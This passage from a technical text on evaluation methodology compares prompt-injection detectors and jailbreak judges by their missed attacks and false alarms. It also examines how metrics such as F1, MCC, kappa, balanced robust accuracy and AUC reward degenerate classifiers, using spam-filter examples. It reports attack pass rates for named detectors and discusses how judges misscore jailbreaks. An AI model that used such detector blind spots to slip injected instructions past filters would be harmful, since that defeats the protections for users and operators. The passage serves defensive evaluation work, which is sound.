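Li and Liu were mainly interested in over-defence, where a detector flags harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. For example, a programmer may ask whether they can ignore a warning, and "ignore" is also common in injected instructions. To measure this, they built NotInject, a set of 339 benign texts. They listed words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and a language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list. GPT-4o-mini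 then wrote 113 sentences containing one of these words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and Li and Liu checked them by hand.

The table shows both kinds of error for eight detectors. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own.

| Detector | Attacks passed | Ordinary benign texts blocked | NotInject texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 2.9% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 6.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
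| Deepset | 8.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 22.6% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 46.8% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 51.4% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.7% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The first three detectors would rank highest in an evaluation on attacks alone, but they block nearly every NotInject text. For each, m + b on NotInject is slightly above 100%, so they separated attacks from these texts no better than random blocking. One of the two attack sets comes from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and similar content. PromptGuard caught 100% of those attacks.

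Li and Liu's summary score is the plain average of a detector's accuracy on attacks, ordinary benign texts and NotInject. Two of the three sets are benign, so a filter that never blocks anything would score 66.7%. ProtectAI v2, the best of the earlier open models by this measure, scored 63.8%. Li and Liu also describe 50% accuracy on NotInject as random guessing, but NotInject contains only benign texts, so a random filter can get any score on it, depending on how often it blocks.

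More recent moderation models rarely block the harmless texts in NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite blocked 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5% and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, blocked none. These low rates suggest little over-defence, but they don't show that the models detect prompt injection. Llama Guard 3 did almost as well on NotInject but let most of the attacks through.

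### What retraining changed

Li and Liu first trained InjecGuard on public collections of attacks and benign prompts, plus attacks in formats that were rare in those collections, such as spreadsheets and web pages. To find words that the resulting model wrongly treated as signs of an attack, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write benign sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the model from scratch with those sentences included.

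| Training data | Attacks passed | Ordinary benign texts blocked | NotInject texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 29.8% | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| + attacks in rare formats | 24.1% | 18.6% | 35.7% |
| + 500 benign sentences | 19.5% | 17.8% | 25.4% |
| + 1,000 benign sentences | 22.6% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| + 2,000 benign sentences | 28.9% | 14.0% | 7.4% |

In the second row, the detector got better on attacks and ordinary benign texts but much worse on NotInject. Adding the benign sentences more than reversed the decline on NotInject, but beyond 500 sentences, each further reduction in blocked NotInject texts came with more missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 sentences, which gave the highest average.

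Part of the gain may come from the similarity between the new training sentences and the test, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both from the same kind of prompt. *PIDS-Bench* supports this concern. Its difficult benign set has 1,472 prompts about security and related topics, 600 composed for the benchmark and 872 taken from public collections of conversations and instructions. Adding difficult benign examples to the training data almost eliminated false positives on the composed prompts but left most of the false positives on the public ones. Using more such examples did not close the gap.

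### Easy benign examples

Even a test with both classes can miss over-defence if its benign prompts are too easy. The best detector trained for *PIDS-Bench* had an F-score of 0.988 on a test set of 3,918 prompts, 53% of them attacks, and blocked only 1.2% of the benign ones. But it blocked 31.4% of 872 difficult benign prompts from public sources and 48.1% of 600 composed ones.

Adding a few difficult prompts to the benign half would have raised the overall false-positive rate only slightly, so an evaluator has to report the difficult texts separately. If 1% of the benign texts resemble the 872 public prompts and the rest are ordinary, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 31.4%, or 1.5%. Raising the threshold would not have helped much either, because in one training run the detector gave about a third of the difficult prompts an attack probability of at least 90%.

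A simple keyword filter shows the same contrast. On the ordinary test set, it blocked no benign prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. On the difficult set, it blocked 22.9% of the prompts. Its few rules rarely match ordinary conversation, so a test on ordinary conversation can't show how often the filter would block people writing about security.

Attacks mislabelled as benign can't explain the false positive rate of 31%. Two people checked a sample of 200 "benign" prompts and agreed on 199 of them, and the first judged only three not to be clearly benign. That rate is still not an estimate of how often the detector would block real users, which depends on how many of them write about such subjects.

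A detector's false positive rate depends on the form of a text as well as its subject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and database records. To get outputs known to be benign, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench without injected text. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks. The table compares false positive rates on these outputs with those on 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and web pages. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs.

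| Detector | Ordinary passages blocked | AgentDojo outputs blocked | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

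JasperLS comes close to a filter that blocks everything. Liu left out two others, the Deepset and Fmops models from Li and Liu's comparison, because they flagged every passage of software documentation. Fmops also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

ProtectAI v2 looks safe on ordinary passages but would stop more than two thirds of the AgentDojo tasks, while Sentinel has the opposite pattern. PIGuard gives the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, so the model Li and Liu had retrained against over-defence still blocked 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming a password change. On a related test set, removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs, so that PIGuard saw only the values, cut its false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks it caught. The formatting seems to have caused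 most of those false alarms.

PIGuard's results on BIPIA show that reporting both error rates isn't always enough. It let through only 7.4% of the attacks and blocked only 0.2% of the benign inputs there, but on AgentDojo it let through 26.9% of the attacks and blocked 20.0% of the benign inputs. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu's test used different attack strings, but the surrounding emails, tables and code were of the same kind, so both the attacks and the benign inputs were easy for PIGuard to classify.

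Labelling mistakes can distort b too. Liu first labelled an output as an attack only if it contained the injected text word for word. AgentDojo had changed the line breaks in longer injections, so this method labelled some attacks as benign and would have counted correct detections as false alarms. Liu then switched to comparing each output with the one from the same tool call in a clean environment.

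### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most inputs to a deployed filter are benign. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, blocks 1% of benign inputs, and sees one attack per thousand inputs. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks and 99,900 benign ones. The detector raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 99 of 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

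π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)b].

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different frequencies of attack.

| Attacks among inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A balanced test set corresponds to the first row. When one input in a thousand is an attack, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

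NotInject is too small to confirm a very low false-positive rate. If a detector blocks none of the 339 texts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still 0.9%, and that bound applies only to texts like those in the set. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms.

A detector can still be useful if only 9% of its alarms are real. An input it flags is about 90 times as likely to be an attack as a random input, and a security team might be willing to read eleven alarms to find one attack. False alarms are more worrying if the filter blocks inputs without human review, because a blocked input never reaches the model, whereas a user can often rephrase a request that a chatbot has refused. Agents also make many tool calls per task. If a detector wrongly blocks each tool output with an independent probability of 1%, it will interrupt 39% of tasks that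 involve 50 outputs.

### Judges that give one answer

The judge in a jailbreak evaluation is in effect a classifier too. If it labels every response "refused", the reported attack success rate is zero for every defence, and if it labels every response "complied", the rate is always 100%. Both judges have equal true and false positive rates, so the true success rate α cancels out of Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the reported rate.

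Less extreme judges shrink the differences between defences. If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, subtracting one system's formula from the other's gives

reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

For example, if a judge labels 60% of successful attacks and 40% of failed attacks as successes, a fall in the true success rate from 90% to 10% would appear as a fall from 58% to 42%.

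Overall agreement with human labels can hide this. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. A judge that always answered "failed" would agree with 78% of those labels. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, agreed with 85.5%. Mu's figures for accuracy, precision and F-score imply that it recognised 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 of the 257 failures as successes. It would therefore report a success rate of 25.8%, which is close to the true 22.1% only because the 30 false positives partly offset the 18 missed successes.

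The judge's errors would cancel out less for a stronger defence. If its error rates stayed the same and a defence cut the true attack success rate to 2%, the judge would report about 13%, so a reduction of more than 90% would look like a reduction of about half. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Mu's 330 responses exclude outright refusals, which are easier to judge. The best judge in the comparison, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly counted only 3.9% of failed attacks as successes.

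Other judges err mostly in the opposite direction. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated judge agreed with 89.0% of 600 human labels. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model that is equally easy to jailbreak in both fields would appear safer in biology.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it can expose a judge that mostly repeats the common answer. It is zero for a judge that always gives the same answer. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the moderation model Llama Guard with human labels on the responses of several chat models. Raw agreement was 79.2% for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, but kappa was 0.12 for Qwen3-8B and 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama Guard's verdicts on Qwen3-8B therefore added little to what a reader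 could guess from the overall frequencies. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports agreement of 88.5% to 97.1% for three language-model judges on 700 responses, but how impressive that is depends on how many of the 700 attacks succeeded.

The more harmful kind of error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a judge should above all avoid counting harmless responses as jailbreaks, and chose Llama Guard for its low false positive rate. That is cautious when the claim is that an attack works, but a claim that a defence works needs a judge that rarely misses a successful jailbreak. Another judge in the same comparison missed 74% of jailbreaks, which would make almost any defence look effective.

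A defence changes the responses, so it can also change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. The researchers recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target system. In a test of a defence, people should therefore label responses from both the defended and the undefended model, with enough successes and failures from each to estimate both error rates.

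## Metrics that give a degenerate classifier no credit

Several common metrics besides Cohen's kappa give little or no credit to a classifier that always predicts the same class. An evaluator can apply these metrics to a classifier under attack by changing what counts as a correct prediction.

### The confusion matrix under attack

In a confusion matrix under attack, an input counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly both before and after the attack. With two classes, every other input goes into the cell for the wrong label. The working filter from earlier correctly classified 930 of 950 ham messages and 40 of 50 spam messages, and an attack then flipped 97 of those answers. If 77 of the flips were ham and 20 were spam, the matrix is:

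| True class | Counted as spam | Counted as ham | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Ham | 97 | 853 | 950 |

The 97 ham errors are the 77 flips plus the 20 messages the filter had blocked before the attack. With spam as the positive class, the filter has 20 true positives (TP), 30 false negatives (FN), 97 false positives (FP) and 853 true negatives (TN).

The attack in this matrix covers both ham and spam. If it covers only spam, the false positives drop from 97 to 20, robust accuracy rises from 87.3% to 95.0%, and the share of "spam" verdicts that are correct rises from 17% to 50%. The filter catches 20 of the 50 spam messages in both cases. An evaluator therefore has to state which classes the attack covered.

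With more than two classes, the attack also determines which wrong label an input gets. This changes how often the classifier seems to predict each label, which affects F1, the Matthews coefficient and kappa, but not robust accuracy in any class.

### Formulas and the value for a constant classifier

Let K be the number of classes and R_c the robust accuracy on class c, which equals A_c(1 − S_c). Balanced robust accuracy is the mean of the R_c, and worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest of them. The F1 score of the positive class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall:

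F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores when each class in turn is the positive one.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true and predicted labels, and runs from −1 to +1:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Cohen's kappa compares robust accuracy with p_e, the agreement one would expect if the predictions had the same frequencies but no connection to the true labels:

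κ = (R − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_e = [(TP + FN)(TP + FP) + (TN + FP)(TN + FN)]/N².

The next table shows what a classifier gets if it always answers k, where π_k is that class's share of the test set.

| Metric | Value for the constant classifier |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | π_k |
| Balanced robust accuracy | 1/K |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 0 |
| F1 of class k | 2π_k/(1 + π_k) |
| F1 of any other class | 0 |
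| Macro F1 | 2π_k/[K(1 + π_k)] |
| MCC | 0/0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 |

MCC is undefined here because one of the predicted totals is zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, assign it a value by replacing the zeros in the matrix with a small number ε and letting ε approach zero. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio goes to zero. Not all software follows this convention. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, return "not a number" whenever a denominator is zero, so anyone averaging their MCC over several test sets would have to decide how to handle the missing values.

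Other metrics become undefined when a class is missing from the test set. Balanced robust accuracy is undefined for a detector tested only on attacks, because its accuracy on benign inputs is 0/0. If the test set contains only benign inputs, a filter that blocks nothing has an F1 score of 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman set to 1. Kappa is undefined if every test input belongs to the class that the classifier always predicts.

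### The constant filter against the working one

The comparison below includes a third filter, which flags only messages from blocked senders. Three of the 50 spam messages and none of the ham come from those senders. The attack edits only the text, so it can't change this filter's predictions.

| Metric under attack | Always "ham" | Sender list | Working filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 95.0% | 95.3% | 87.3% |
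| Balanced robust accuracy | 50.0% | 53.0% | 64.9% |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 0% | 6% | 40% |
| F1, spam | 0 | 0.113 | 0.240 |
| F1, ham | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.931 |
| Macro F1 | 0.487 | 0.545 | 0.585 |
| MCC | 0 by convention | 0.239 | 0.202 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.108 | 0.182 |

Balanced robust accuracy reverses the ranking given by plain robust accuracy. The working filter scores 64.9%, the average of 89.8% on ham and 40% on spam. Every other metric except the F1 score of ham also puts the working filter ahead of the constant one. But MCC ranks the sender list highest, although the list misses 47 of the 50 spam messages.

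Macro F1 can give the constant filter a score of almost 0.5. The score is 0.333 when the two classes are the same size, and it approaches 0.5 as the class the filter always predicts comes to dominate the test set. A macro F1 of 0.49 could therefore come from a poor but functioning classifier on balanced data or, on very unbalanced data, from one that ignores its input.

### When F1 hides a constant answer

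The F1 score of the positive class is zero if the classifier never predicts that class, but it can be very high if the classifier predicts it for every input. Precision then equals the share of positives in the test set, π, and recall is 1, so F1 is 2π/(1 + π). If 90% of the test inputs are attacks, a detector that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.947.

Chicco and Jurman give an example with 91 positive and 9 negative cases, in which a classifier gets 90 of the positives right and every negative wrong. Its F1 score is 0.95 and its accuracy 90%, but its MCC is −0.03.

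F1 fails here because its formula leaves out the true negatives. Baygin and colleagues show this with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. As the number of true negatives rises from zero to 10,000, F1 stays at 0.900 while MCC rises from −0.100 to 0.899. Another of their examples happens to have the same four counts as the working filter before the attack. Its F1 score is 0.727 with spam as the positive class and 0.984 with ham, so an F1 score is hard to interpret when a paper doesn't name the positive class.

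### Balanced robustness in practice

Wang and colleagues proposed balanced robust accuracy as a standard metric in the paper that introduced TAET, the training method for long-tailed data. They call it "balanced robustness" and define it as the mean, over all classes, of the share of each class's perturbed images that the network classifies correctly. They argue that research on long-tailed recognition commonly uses balanced accuracy, whereas research on robustness with long-tailed data had used ordinary accuracy. They believe they were the first to use the metric in this setting, and expect it to matter most in fields such as medicine.

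The medical experiment shows why the metric should be reported with its baseline. It used networks trained on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven categories, the largest almost 59 times the size of the smallest. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 14.3%. MART and TRADES are two established variants of adversarial training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

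| Method | Balanced accuracy | Balanced robustness, AutoAttack | Share lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 18.4% | 15.1% | 18% |
| TRADES | 18.9% | 10.5% | 44% |
| AT-BSL | 48.6% | 21.0% | 57% |
| TAET | 48.4% | 21.7% | 55% |

MART loses by far the smallest share of its accuracy under attack, but it had little to lose because its accuracy on clean images is only four points above that of a classifier that always predicts the same class. Under attack, TRADES is less accurate than that baseline. The two best methods reach 21%, about seven points above it, so a reader who assumes a baseline of zero might overestimate them.

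The TRADES result also shows a weakness of balanced robust accuracy. Suppose a filter classifies 80% of each class correctly and an attack flips half of those correct answers. Its balanced robust accuracy is 40%. If a defence makes the filter give every input the same answer, balanced robust accuracy rises to 50%, so the defence appears to add ten points. MCC also rises, from −0.2 to 0 by convention. Worst-class robust accuracy doesn't have this problem, because a constant classifier always scores 0%, the lowest possible value.

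An average over classes can also hide a very weak class. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, MART had higher balanced robustness than AT-BSL, 30.1% against 26.9%. But among the five rarest classes, MART's lowest accuracy was 8.5%, on ships, while AT-BSL's was 19%, on trucks. Which network is better depends on whether an attacker can choose the class.

Measured worst-class accuracy tends to be too low because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a network has a true robust accuracy of 50% on each of ten classes, and the test set has 100 images per class, the lowest of the ten measured values will average about 42%. The bias grows with the number of classes and shrinks with the number of test images per class.

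Balancing also makes the estimate less precise when one class is small. In the spam example, each spam message moves balanced robust accuracy by one percentage point and each ham message by a twentieth of a point. The 95% interval around the working filter's 64.9% runs from about 58% to 72%. That is precise enough to distinguish the working filter from the constant filter, but probably not from a defence that scores 60%.

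### The dispute over the Matthews coefficient

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for all binary classification because, they argue, a high MCC requires good results in all four cells of the confusion matrix. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) extends the argument to balanced accuracy, and *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) makes a similar case against ROC AUC, the most popular metric based on scores.

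The argument against balanced accuracy compares it with MCC on four rates: recall on each class, and the share of each kind of verdict that is correct. A high MCC guarantees that all four are high, while high balanced accuracy guarantees only three. Chicco and colleagues give an example with 100,000 positive cases and 10 negative ones, in which the classifier gets 90% of each class right. Balanced accuracy is 0.9, but only 9 of the 10,009 negative verdicts are correct, and MCC is 0.027. They call balanced accuracy misleading here, but it does describe how well the classifier separates the classes. Most of the negative verdicts are wrong because negatives are rare, just as most of a good detector's alarms are false when attacks are rare.

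Chicco and colleagues also derive the exact relation between the two metrics. Informedness is the sum of the two recalls minus 1, or 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. If π is the share of positives in the test set and β the share of inputs that the classifier labels positive, then

MCC = √[π(1 − π)/(β(1 − β))] × informedness.

This explains the sender list's success. Its informedness is only 0.06, but it labels 0.3% of messages as spam, so the square root is 3.99. The working filter has an informedness of 0.298 and labels 11.7% of messages as spam under attack, so its square root is 0.68. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticises MCC for this factor, which grows as the decisions become more one-sided. That is a drawback when trying to spot a collapsed classifier. In one of Chicco and colleagues' own examples, a classifier recognises all 90,000 positive cases but only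 one of 11 negative ones. Its informedness is 0.09, but its MCC is 0.30.

MCC also changes with the class mix, even if the classifier stays the same. *Mind your prevalence!* describes a model restricted to the half of its cases on which it should be most reliable. Sensitivity rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.89, but MCC falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the share of positives rises from 60% to 90%. The paper recommends calculating MCC as if the classes were equal in size. By the formula above, MCC calculated this way rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

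Medical guidance on MCC is inconsistent. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, presents MCC as robust to class imbalance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared metrics over 9,261 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and found that MCC and kappa are lower when the positive class is very rare or very common. Both descriptions can be true, since a metric may give no credit for always predicting the majority class and still be unsuitable for comparing test sets with different class balances.

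The advocates concede much of this. Chicco and colleagues advise against comparing MCC values from different datasets, and state that only informedness and balanced accuracy measure how far a classifier is from guessing. They illustrate this with students who copy some of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. Informedness equals the share they copied, however many of the correct answers are yes. Informedness is the same quantity as g = 2A − 1, the share of messages that the filter in an earlier example labelled correctly without guessing.

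Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, argues that even informedness is independent of the class mix only if the test labels are correct. He simulated a classifier with 80% recall on both classes and scored it against labels containing 2%, 10% or 18% errors. In a test set with 5% spam and 10% random label errors, most messages labelled "spam" are mislabelled ham. Such a classifier's apparent recall on spam therefore drops from 80% to 39%, and its apparent balanced accuracy from 80% to 59%. With equal classes, the same error rate would reduce apparent balanced accuracy only to 74%.

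Label errors can also inflate a classifier's score if they fall on the inputs it gets wrong. Foody gives the example of a coin-tossing classifier scored against labels with 30% errors of this kind. If the classes are equal, the coin toss is really wrong on 500 of 1,000 inputs, but the bad labels make 300 of those errors look correct, and MCC is 0.6. This could happen in text classification if a language model supplied the test labels and the classifier under test had learned the same mistakes.

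*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* prefers expected cost, which requires the evaluator to put a price on each kind of error. If a missed spam message costs c_s and a blocked ham message c_h, the total costs under attack are:

- constant filter: 50c_s;
- sender list: 47c_s;
- working filter: 30c_s + 97c_h.

The working filter does the least harm of the three only if missing a spam message is more than about 5.7 times as bad as blocking a ham message. Balanced accuracy implicitly sets that ratio at 19, the ratio of ham to spam in the test set. Many people would put it below 1, because they would rather delete some spam themselves than lose a legitimate message.

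Balanced robust accuracy is better for testing whether a classifier still distinguishes the classes under attack, while expected cost is better for deciding whether to use it. A high MCC rules out a degenerate classifier, but a middling one is hard to interpret without the class proportions. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that rates which ignore prevalence give only a partial view, so papers should print the confusion matrix, from which readers can compute any of these metrics.

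### Curves and low false positive rates

The metrics so far depend on a single decision threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the positive class against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A classifier that gives every input the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

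A classifier that gives every input the same label may still have a high AUC, because its scores can vary. If a filter's spam scores all lie between 0.01 and 0.40, it never flags anything at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUC could be close to 1. The AUC then shows that a better threshold exists, but it doesn't measure how the filter performs at the threshold the operator is using.

For detectors of adversarial examples, *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) prefers AUC to accuracy because AUC doesn't depend on well-calibrated probabilities. Baygin and colleagues confirm this with three sets of predictions that differ only in the scale of the logits. All three have an AUC of 0.825, although one is clearly overconfident and another underconfident.

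AUC averages over the whole curve, while operators usually care about its left end, where false positives are rare. The earlier filter, whose scores are normally distributed around −2 for ham and +2 for spam, shows how much this matters. The last two columns give the share of spam caught when the threshold is set for a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

| Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
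|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Spam scores lowered by 1.5 | 0.961 | 56.9% | 27.8% |
| Also ham scores raised by 1.5 | 0.760 | 9.2% | 1.8% |

In the second row, AUC is still above 0.96, but at the stricter setting the filter catches little more than a quarter of the spam, down from four fifths.

Like balanced accuracy, AUC doesn't change with the class mix. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated each negative 99 times. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, dropped from 0.884 to 0.354.

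With only 950 ham messages, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives, so a single odd message can determine the threshold. The evaluator should also choose the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed during the attack, since an operator can't readjust it after seeing which messages were attacks.

### Scores from an attack that stops early

Most attacks on text stop once the label flips, so the final scores are unsuitable for a ROC curve. Suppose that all ham messages have spam scores between 0.05 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. An attack lowers the score of every spam message to 0.49 and stops. The attack success rate on spam is 100%, but every spam message still scores higher than every ham message, so the AUC is 1. If the attack had continued, it might have lowered the spam scores to 0.02, which would make the AUC 0.

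The curve is too optimistic at thresholds where a real attacker would have had a reason to continue the attack. These are thresholds below 0.5 for spam and above 0.5 for ham that someone tries to get blocked. An attack on ham that stopped at 0.51 might have reached 0.95, so false positive rates look too low at the high thresholds a cautious operator would use.

A worst-case curve requires the lowest score that the attack can find for each positive input and the highest for each negative one, over the full budget. If only one operating point matters, the evaluator can use less computation by fixing the threshold first and attacking that threshold. The attack can then stop as soon as an input is misclassified without affecting the result.

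*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) follows the first approach for detectors that should have low confidence on images from outside their training classes. For each such image, it records the highest confidence that any of several attacks finds within the permitted perturbation, and calculates an "adversarial AUC" from those values. The attacks may miss the true maximum, so this AUC may be too high. The paper therefore also computes a "guaranteed AUC" from a proven upper limit on the confidence, and the true worst-case AUC lies between the two.

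*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) gives a lower bound on AUC without running any attacks. Its networks' scores can't change by more than the distance the input moves, so an attacker with budget ε can shift any score by at most ε. Moving the two groups of scores towards each other by ε gives an AUC that no attack within that budget can push lower. The last row of the table above uses the same calculation with ε = 1.5. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that replace words.

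### An attack that finds nothing

Apart from such proven bounds, every metric here depends on the altered inputs that the attack finds. If the classifier's confidence scores give the attack no signal and it changes no predictions, the confusion matrix under attack is the same as the clean one. The working filter would then have a balanced robust accuracy of 88.9%, a worst-class robust accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.715, however many adversarial examples exist.

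Wang and colleagues' main comparison shows how much the choice of attack can change a balanced metric. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET's balanced robustness was 57.6% under C&W, 42 points ahead of AT-BSL, but 30.6% under AutoAttack, five points ahead. An evaluator who had run only C&W could have balanced the classes, checked the worst one and computed every coefficient in this section without any sign that a stronger attack would nearly halve TAET's score.

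## Baselines and diagnostic checks

Balanced metrics don't show whether an attack is weak, and strengthening the attack doesn't fix an unsuitable test set, so an evaluator has to check for each problem separately. Much of this work takes little effort, because several checks only add a row to the results table and others reuse stored predictions.

### Baselines for every results table

Suppose a defence produced the working filter and, as before, an attack that replaces words one for one flips 97 of its 970 correct answers. The table adds six comparisons on the same 950 ham and 50 spam messages. The results for the constant filter and the guesser follow from the class shares, and the other new numbers are invented.

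| Classifier and edits | A | S | R | Balanced R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ham", attacked | 95.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Guesses at the class shares, one try | 90.5% | 5.2% | 85.8% | 45.3% |
| Length rule, attacked | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 78.0% |
| Undefended filter, attacked | 98.0% | 35.1% | 63.6% | 34.4% |
| Defended filter, attacked | 97.0% | 10.0% | 87.3% | 64.9% |
| Defended filter, no edits | 97.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 88.9% |
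| Defended filter, random edits | 97.0% | 2.5% | 94.6% | 83.9% |

The constant filter shows how much robust accuracy (R) comes from the class mix alone. The defended filter has a lower R than the constant filter, so only the balanced column can support a claim for the defence.

The guesser ignores the message and answers "ham" 95% of the time and "spam" 5% of the time. Its clean accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares, Σπ_c². If it draws a new answer for the altered text, it is right on both the original and the altered text with probability Σπ_c³, which gives an attack success rate about half that of the defended filter. Its answers also have the same class mix as the test set, so a realistic mix of predictions doesn't show that a classifier uses the text.

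The length rule flags every message of more than 100 words, including 30 of the 50 spam messages and 38 of the 950 ham messages. Replacing words one for one never changes its output. It beats the defended filter even on balanced robust accuracy. The rule is robust under this threat model, although a spammer could defeat it by writing shorter messages. If a defended model does no better than such a rule, its results are weak evidence that it can recognise altered spam by its wording.

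A keyword rule, such as flagging every message that contains "free", is a useful additional baseline because word replacement can defeat it. If the rule's clean accuracy is close to the model's, the test set is so easy that high accuracy is little evidence of the model's quality. The evaluator should choose the length limit or the keywords using the training data.

Comparing the defended filter with the undefended one shows what the defence added, if the models are otherwise identical. Other differences can distort the comparison. For example, Raina and colleagues found that normalized gradients alone made an ordinary model look far more robust than most adversarially trained ones.

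If a classifier always gives the same text the same label, running the evaluation with no edits should give an attack success rate of exactly zero. A higher rate comes from the evaluation code, which might format the attacked texts differently or leave some randomness switched on. The code can also hide an attack by cutting long texts at a maximum length. This may remove an adversarial suffix before the text reaches the model, and the results under attack will then match the results without edits.

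Comparing the attack with random edits of the same size, given the same number of tries, shows how much the attack's search contributed. Here, random edits account for about a quarter of the attack's success.

### Checks on stored predictions

The easiest check is to count the labels, both in the whole test set and among the correctly classified inputs that the attack tried to change. If one class makes up 95% of those inputs, the headline rate mostly reflects that class. The count also shows whether any class has no correctly classified inputs, in which case its rate is undefined rather than zero.

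Next, the evaluator can compare how often the classifier gives each label before and after the attack. The table shows this for a balanced test set, where every filter except the constant one is almost perfect before the attack.

| Filter | Labelled spam before | Labelled spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Always "ham" | 0% | 0% |
| Answers "spam" to any altered text | 50% | 100% |
| Withstands the attack | 50% | 50% |
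| Gives the attack no signal | 50% | 50% |
| Loses every correct answer | 50% | 50% |

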